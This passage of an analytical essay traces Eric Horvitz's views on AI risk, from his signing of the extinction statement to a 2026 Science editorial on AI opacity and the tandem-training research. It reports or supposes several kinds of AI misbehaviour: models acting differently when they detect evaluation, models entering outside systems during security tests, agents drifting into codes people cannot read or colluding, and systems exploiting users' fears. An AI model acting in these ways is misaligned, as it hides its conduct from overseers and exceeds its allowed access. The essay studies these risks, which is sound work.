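The Center for AI Safety's longer list of signatories includes Bart Selman, so both chairs of the sceptical AAAI panel endorsed the statement. David McAllester, Sheila McIlraith and Michael Wellman, who were also on the panel, signed it too, and there may have been others. Some of them may have been sceptics who changed their minds, but McAllester was already telling people in 2009 that the singularity would definitely come. He and Horvitz, who had just ranked an AI takeover last among his concerns, could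 both sign because the statement did not require them to agree on how likely the danger was.

### The essay on human flourishing

Microsoft published Horvitz's essay *Reflections* on its blog on the same day as the statement. The essay introduced the AI Anthology, a collection he had organised with OpenAI's support. He had given twenty experts from different fields confidential early access to GPT-4 and asked them two questions: how the technology and its successors might contribute to human flourishing, and how society could guide it to achieve the greatest benefit.

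The essay is mostly hopeful. Horvitz compared AI to language, the printing press and electricity, and stressed staying optimistic about what it could do for people. He also raised worries about jobs, credit for artists whose work the models learn from, and how people would feel once AI rivalled them in intellectual and artistic creation. He asked how malicious actors might exploit the new abilities, and called for technical innovations and policies to guard against "malicious uses and unintended consequences". He did not mention extinction or loss of control, though either could count as an unintended consequence.

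The omission is only weak evidence about his state of mind, because he was introducing a project about benefits and may well have finished the essay before he saw the statement. Still, one might expect someone recently alarmed about human extinction to hint at it.

Horvitz does not seem to have explained publicly why he signed. His website links to the Fortune interview and the essay but not to the statement. Readers have to infer his reasons from what he said before and after signing.

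### Had he raised his estimate of the risk?

The simplest explanation is that GPT-4 frightened him. It had surprised him, he expected further jumps, and he told Mathews that things were "going faster than we thought". He could naturally have concluded that powerful AI was closer than he had believed in 2015.

However, the timing does not fit a change of mind well. Horvitz had been using GPT-4 since the previous autumn, so it had already surprised him when he told Mathews that a takeover concerned him least. Something else would have to have changed his mind in May, and he never mentioned anything that did. His remark about speed was about bad actors and adversaries using AI as a weapon.

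His comments after signing are stronger evidence against a large change. In early 2024 he appeared on the medical podcast The Doctor's Art, in an episode titled *Human Flourishing in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. A host asked whether he worried that even the people building AI did not know exactly what was happening inside it or where it was going. Horvitz answered that he took comfort from more than 100,000 years of people making tools and adapting to them. Later he said he was deliberately calling AI's problems "rough edges versus catastrophes", because he believed humans "will always remain as overseers in control".

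That "always" is more confident than anything in his 2015 article with Dietterich, and the history of tools does little to support it. Electricity and the telephone disrupted people's lives, but neither could pursue a goal against its users' wishes. Horvitz also described the reviews and safety tests that Microsoft carried out before releasing a product. These are a better reason for confidence, but only in systems whose dangers the reviewers can detect.

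Horvitz may still have raised his estimate of the risk from tiny to small. "Least concerned" is a ranking, and a risk can grow tenfold and still rank last. He also never gave a probability.

### A small chance of a very large loss

Horvitz could also have signed without changing his estimate, if he thought that even a small chance of extinction deserved priority. Some illustrative arithmetic, which is not his, shows how this could work. Suppose there is a 20% chance over some period of a pandemic that kills 20 million people. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the toll:

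0.2 × 20 million = 4 million

Now suppose that over the same period AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive:

0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million

With these invented figures, the pandemic is 200 times as likely as an AI takeover, but the takeover accounts for twice as many expected deaths. Someone could therefore think a takeover very unlikely, worry mostly about something else, and still sign the statement without contradicting themselves.

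The result depends heavily on the chance of extinction. At 1 in 2,000, the expected tolls from AI and the pandemic are equal. At one in a million, the expected toll from AI drops to 8,000 deaths, and the pandemic's is 500 times as large. Nobody can measure this probability, and "very small", the phrase Horvitz and Dietterich used in 2015, could mean a chance above or below 1 in 2,000. Priorities should also depend on how much an effort would reduce each risk, which the arithmetic leaves out. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent would give the AI risk more weight.

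This explanation fits Horvitz's record best. He had long supported research into loss of control while doubting it would happen, and weighing probabilities against stakes was routine in his field. But signing the statement went further than his 2015 call for more research, because he was now endorsing making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside nuclear war. If his estimate of the risk had not changed, he must either have come to think that a small risk deserved more than research or have read the statement loosely.

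### Did he have misuse in mind?

"Extinction from AI" could include people using AI to make a weapon that kills everyone, as well as a machine escaping control. Bova reports in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* that Hendrycks's list of pathways to disaster included AI helping people create bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. The center's eight categories of risk, as described in the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023), ranged from AI-designed chemical weapons and personalised disinformation to synthetic minds that people could no longer control.

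Misuse was also the risk Horvitz talked about most. In the Pioneers of AI interview, he named disinformation and biosecurity as his two main concerns. He feared that disinformation might leave his grandchildren's generation unable to tell what was true, and he said malevolent actors could use AI to design new toxins or make pathogens more dangerous.

Disinformation could do serious damage to a democracy, but it is hard to see how it would kill everyone. Biological weapons fit the extinction statement much better, but Horvitz didn't mention them in the Fortune interview, and he made his remarks about them on the two podcasts after he had signed. He also called the two worries of January 2025 "short to midterm concerns", so he may have had other worries about the longer term.

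In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks made a distinction that counts against this explanation. He listed malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks, and said that industry and governments "also" had to confront the risk that future AIs could threaten human existence. The press release did not bind Horvitz, and the sentence he signed does not make this distinction. He may well have had biological misuse partly in mind, but if he meant only misuse, most readers would take the sentence to mean more than he did.

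### Company interests

Critics suspected the industry's signers of serving their employers. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, argued that the statement's lack of detail must have appealed to company leaders, since the sentence made their technology sound powerful without committing them to anything that might limit their options. A critic in the magazine Undark wrote that "doomsaying is great marketing." The Los Angeles Times reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected the warnings might be connected to AI executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had earlier asked for regulation and then helped to shape it.

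Microsoft's behaviour fits this criticism. Its leaders rejected a pause that would have hurt the company, and two of its senior officers then signed a statement that did not require the company to do anything. Horvitz had a senior role in Microsoft's AI work and good reason to want it to continue.

But that shows only that signing was convenient for him. His interest in the subject went back to 2008, long before Microsoft had GPT-4 to sell, and many people with no AI products signed too, including the environmental writer Bill McKibben. Horvitz also kept telling interviewers that a takeover was the least of his concerns, which doesn't fit the idea that he was trying to advertise AI by making it sound terrifying. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked for a new regulator and government licences for the most advanced models, but Horvitz told Mathews that existing agencies should regulate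 particular uses of AI, as they had done with automation for decades.

Microsoft's interests could just as easily have encouraged his reassurances. A company adding a chatbot to its search engine benefits when its chief scientist calls an AI takeover science fiction and prefers faster research to a pause. If those interests influenced him at all, they may have affected his April comments to Fortune more than his decision to sign the statement in May.

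## Warnings that people may stop understanding AI, 2024–2026

In 2009 Horvitz told New Scientist that AI researchers were close to creating systems too complex and opaque for people to understand. Such systems were in wide use by 2023, when he told Mathews that no one understood everything happening inside models like GPT-4. People's inability to understand AI systems then became one of his regular subjects. In *A Moment in Time for AI*, Horvitz (2024) wrote that the capabilities of neural networks were emerging "faster than our understanding of their underlying principles".

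He compared these networks with the AI of his early career, which he and others had built on the mathematics of probability and choice. A typical tool was the Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, such as a disease or a symptom, and each arc shows how one affects the probability of another. If such a system gave a doctor bad advice, an engineer could look for the faulty probability and correct it. Horvitz told Pioneers of AI that in those years "we kind of understood everything about what we were doing".

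A large neural network stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, and nobody chose what any of them should mean. Researchers therefore have to experiment on it to find out how it works, and Horvitz compared this to studying a nervous system. He hoped that over the next decade researchers would connect their observations to established theories of reasoning and action.

In 2024 he treated AI's opacity mainly as an exciting scientific puzzle. The risks he listed were to media integrity, biosecurity, fairness, safety, reliability, privacy and security. He did not list loss of control, although he had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. He did want people to watch for subtle effects of AI on human dignity and agency (the ability to make and act on one's own decisions).

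Horvitz also wrote in this essay that Asilomar was chosen for the AAAI panel because of its symbolic connection to the biologists' 1975 meeting, whereas in 2009 he and Selman had said they chose it mainly as a good place to reflect. The newer account makes the panel sound more like a response to danger than the chairs' report did.

### Talks before the editorial

When Horvitz spoke at MIT on 29 October 2025, he worried that AI was weakening people's agency and creativity, according to The Tech's *Microsoft Chief Science Officer Dr. Eric Horvitz discusses the promises and perils* (2025). He approved of a tool that suggests changes to an essay someone has written, but not of one that writes the whole essay for them.

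He also predicted that in 50 years people would look back on transformers, the neural-network design behind today's language models, as "a Franklin stove". If he is right, researchers who work out how transformers operate may have to start again with whatever replaces them.

The most concrete danger he described at MIT was biological. His team had used AI to generate variants of a toxin, and a biotech company's screening system marked them as safe. A government official suggested calling this "the first zero-day for AI and biosecurity". A zero-day is a security flaw that attackers can exploit before defenders know about it. The official also advised the team not to distribute its paper, and the team held it back. The danger was misuse, but the safeguard failed because its designers had not anticipated what AI could produce.

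AAAI returned to the subject of its 2009 panel in March 2025, when it published a report on the future of AI research. The report included a chapter on the possibility of artificial general intelligence, which was also the topic of the first video discussion that followed. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) lists the speakers as Horvitz, Stuart Russell and Holger Hoos, a computer scientist at Aachen and Leiden. Russell had earlier criticised AI100's first report for suggesting that superhuman machines were probably impossible.

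At Stanford on 24 February 2026, Horvitz said AI would change the "trajectory of human existence". He expected businesses and society to absorb the technology more slowly than it advanced, which he called an "impedance mismatch", a term from electronics for poorly matched circuits. Asked about safety assessments, he said companies producing AI models would at some point "become like electric power companies". The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026) interpreted this to mean that the companies could not guarantee safety in every use of their models.

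That is hard to reconcile with what he told the BBC in 2015, when he expected people to keep control of AI because developers would be careful about how they released it. The comparison with electricity is also too generous to the developers. An electricity company cannot supervise everything its customers plug in, but engineers understand electricity well enough to write safety standards for sockets and appliances, and nobody understands large AI models that well.

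Still, the talk was mostly hopeful. Horvitz predicted that AI would help cure or control diseases like Alzheimer's within the current generation's lifetime, and one student welcomed the change from Silicon Valley's "alarmist nature". On 19 May he accepted an award for excellence in health care at Columbia University's nursing school. Columbia Nursing's *Celebrating the Class of 2026* (2026) quotes him telling the graduates that intelligence in health care is "not just prediction" and also depends on relationships and trust.

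### The Science editorial

Horvitz's tone was darker in *A narrowing window to understand AI*, a June 2026 editorial in the journal *Science* that he wrote with Robert West, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL. They warned that people might permanently lose the chance to understand AI. Pettersen (2026), in *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*, quotes their fear that people would come to depend on systems they could "neither adequately understand nor effectively guide".

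Dependence on AI could make the loss permanent. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports that Horvitz and West wanted people to catch risks before they became too deeply embedded to undo. For instance, a hospital that has reorganised its work around an AI system cannot easily switch it off if its reasoning turns out to be faulty.

Their argument rests on three trends: AI systems increasingly build other AI systems, communicate with one another, and learn about the people who use them.

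### AI systems that build AI systems

Horvitz and West wrote that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems "through recursive cycles that can outpace human understanding". They called the result "operational opacity", meaning that people can see a system performing better but know less and less about why.

Suppose an AI system tries 1,000 changes to how its successor learns and keeps the 40 that raise the successor's test scores. Engineers can confirm the improvement without knowing why those 40 changes work or how they affect one another. If the successor then does the same for the next system, the number of unexplained changes grows.

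This sounds like the start of an intelligence explosion, which Horvitz had doubted in 2015 because computational complexity limits reasoning. But that argument doesn't rule out people losing track of AI even if it improves slowly and steadily, since the changes would only have to arrive faster than people could study them.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* describes The AI Scientist, a system that generates research papers. One of its three submissions passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The system's common failures included underdeveloped ideas, faulty experiments and inaccurate citations. The paper also cautions that once a method begins to work in machine learning, it often improves surprisingly fast.

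The AI Scientist's failures are evidence that it cannot run the whole cycle of AI research without people. They are weaker evidence against operational opacity, because engineers can set the goals and approve every change without knowing why a change works.

As a remedy, Horvitz and West proposed that AI systems that help develop other systems should also produce documentation, explanations and tools for examining what they have built. But a system that gets its citations wrong, as The AI Scientist did, might also describe its own work wrongly. People would have to check this material carefully, which could take much of the effort it was meant to save.

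### AI agents that drift from human language

AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, increasingly work with one another. Horvitz and West expected their exchanges to move away from human language and patterns of reasoning. They used the term "interactional opacity" for behaviour that remains coherent among the agents but becomes hard for people to interpret.

Even without trying to hide anything, two agents could develop a code that people can't follow. If developers reward them only for finishing a job quickly, nothing in that reward favors full sentences over a shorter code that works as well. West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, cite a similar case in a single model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose written reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. They explain that a model trained only to reach correct answers has no incentive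 to reason in a way people can follow.

Horvitz and West wanted researchers to study these communities of agents closely and to encourage forms of communication that people can understand.

### AI systems that learn about people

The third trend concerns agents that stay with a person for a long time. They may learn what the person likes and also what drives those preferences, "such as fear, uncertainty, and the need for social belonging". Meanwhile, the person understands the agent less and less. Pettersen says that Horvitz and West feared that systems built to win approval or hold attention would gradually weaken people's curiosity, scepticism and resistance.

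This imbalance matters for control because most safeguards rely partly on people to notice that a system is behaving badly and be willing to stop it. In 2015 Dietterich treated a machine that talks people into giving it more resources as science fiction. Horvitz and West did not predict such a machine, but a system with a detailed model of someone's fears would be better able to persuade that person.

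They also worried that people would "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". Pettersen connects this to research by Lee and colleagues (2025) indicating that people may think less critically about a task when they are very confident in the AI tool helping them. The same tools can support reflection under other conditions, so the loss of interest is not inevitable. But when a system is nearly always right, users have little reason to keep checking it, and they may be out of practice when it fails.

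Horvitz and West made preserving human agency "a central goal". That goal is harder to turn into an engineering requirement than documentation or readable messages. A company can measure whether customers like an assistant much more easily than whether it has made them less sceptical.

### Tandem training

West and Horvitz had already worked on making AI easier to follow. They developed "tandem training" with Ashton Anderson of the University of Toronto and Ece Kamar of Microsoft. The method trains a strong language model to write solutions that a weaker model can continue. Horvitz lists it on his website as "a push for interpretability".

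West and colleagues give the example of proving that the first n whole numbers add up to n(n+1)/2. A strong model might begin with a generating function, a correct but advanced technique that many people could not follow. A proof by induction, which checks the first case and then shows that each case leads to the next, would be easier for a person to take over halfway through.

They did not try to write down what makes a solution intelligible. They counted a solution as intelligible to a weaker model if that model could take over at random points without causing the attempt to fail. The training has five steps:

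1. The strong model, called the senior, and the weak one, called the junior, receive the same problem.
2. They write one answer together. At each new word, the computer in effect tosses a coin to decide which of them continues.
3. A program checks whether the final answer is correct.
4. If it is, training makes the senior more likely to write that way again. If not, the basic version of the method discards the attempt.
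5. The process repeats with new problems. The junior never changes, and after training the senior works alone.

A small calculation with invented figures shows why this discourages obscure writing. Suppose the junior takes over four times in a solution. It goes wrong 30% of the time after unfamiliar notation, but only 5% of the time after plain wording. The chances that it gets through all four turns are:

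Unfamiliar notation: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 24%

Plain wording: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 81%

The plain style would therefore succeed, and be reinforced, more than three times as often, although nobody told the senior to avoid the notation.

West and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of 8,792 school arithmetic problems, and versions of Llama 2, a model from 2023. The senior model had extra training on these problems and solved 39% of the test questions. It had also learned to repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, which served as the experiment's "jargon". The junior model solved 24% and did not use the brackets.

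Before tandem training, 99% of the senior's answers contained the brackets, but within 20 updates to the model, none did. When the researchers trained the senior alone with the same rewards, the figure stayed at 99%, so the junior's participation had removed the jargon.

The senior's accuracy fell to 33% at that point and later settled at around 30%. West and colleagues suspected the basic method was at fault, because discarding failed attempts left the senior learning mostly from easy problems. Accuracy also fell from 40% to 34% when the senior trained alone. They then tried a version that treated failures as examples to avoid and gave less weight to the junior's words. Accuracy stayed at around 40%, and the brackets still disappeared.

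In another test, the junior worked in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian. The senior switched from English to the junior's language within 80 updates for Bulgarian and within 50 for the other three languages. When both models started in languages other than English, the senior wrote in English for a time before switching to the junior's language. English was apparently a common language in which the pair got more answers right.

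The experiment shows that a strong model can learn to suit a weaker one without anyone defining what "suitable" means. This is useful because developers will often not know in advance which habits of a powerful system will confuse people. But the experiment involved no people, and the brackets were never hard for a person to read. The senior model's work became easier for Llama 2 to continue, which may or may not make a model easier for a human to understand.

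West and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of task, on one benchmark, with one simple training algorithm. They also warn that models good at continuing each other's work might collude more effectively, or produce reasoning more persuasive in undesirable ways. If both models were trained at the same time, they might develop a private code, so the researchers recommend audits and requirements that the models use human language.

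Text that is easy to continue may not reveal how a model reached its answer. A much stronger system might also find solutions that no weaker partner could continue, even if it wrote clearly. Tandem training would discourage such solutions, so developers would have to choose between a more capable system and one that people can follow.

### Can people oversee what they do not understand?

People rely on many things they understand poorly, and it is fair to ask why AI should be different. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) compares neural networks with Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate an answer by running a calculation many times with random inputs. Physicists found some of these simulations useful even though they were inscrutable in practice.

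The same reasoning can apply to oversight. An inspector might test what an AI system does, limit what it can access and shut it down if it misbehaves, all without knowing how it works inside.

Horvitz and West accepted part of this and did not ask people to understand every line of code or every parameter (an adjustable number inside a model). They argued that scientific understanding is often partial, that it can come at several levels, and that even partial understanding helps people catch risks early. Pettersen compares this to medicine, where a physician can treat a patient without knowing every molecular process in the body.

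This makes their position more reasonable but also less definite. If partial understanding is enough, people need to know how much is enough, and that surely depends on the job. A system that recommends films needs less scrutiny than one that controls a power grid. Without such a standard, it is hard to tell whether the window is closing or has already closed.

Horvitz and West's strongest reply is that AI models are increasingly aware of when they are being evaluated, whereas a physics simulation does not behave differently because a physicist is checking it. A model might therefore give the answers its evaluators expect instead of answers that reflect its underlying reasoning. TechRadar reports that Horvitz and West wanted developers to supplement standard benchmarks with tests closer to real use. That would help, but a model that can recognise a test might recognise a realistic one too.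 Inspectors could not then rely on behaviour alone and would need some knowledge of the model's internal workings to know whether to trust the results.

Limits on what a system can reach may also fail. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models had entered real outside systems during security tests. This is an example of the "temporary losses of control" that Dietterich and Horvitz said in 2015 they wanted researchers to study. Horvitz does not seem to have commented publicly on this or added to his warning that autumn.

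In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz gives OpenAI and Meta credit for disclosing similar incidents. But nobody outside the laboratories could have discovered, reproduced or verified them. Outsiders lacked access to the models and the test results, so even a perfect method for explaining how AI works would not have helped them unless the companies let them use it.
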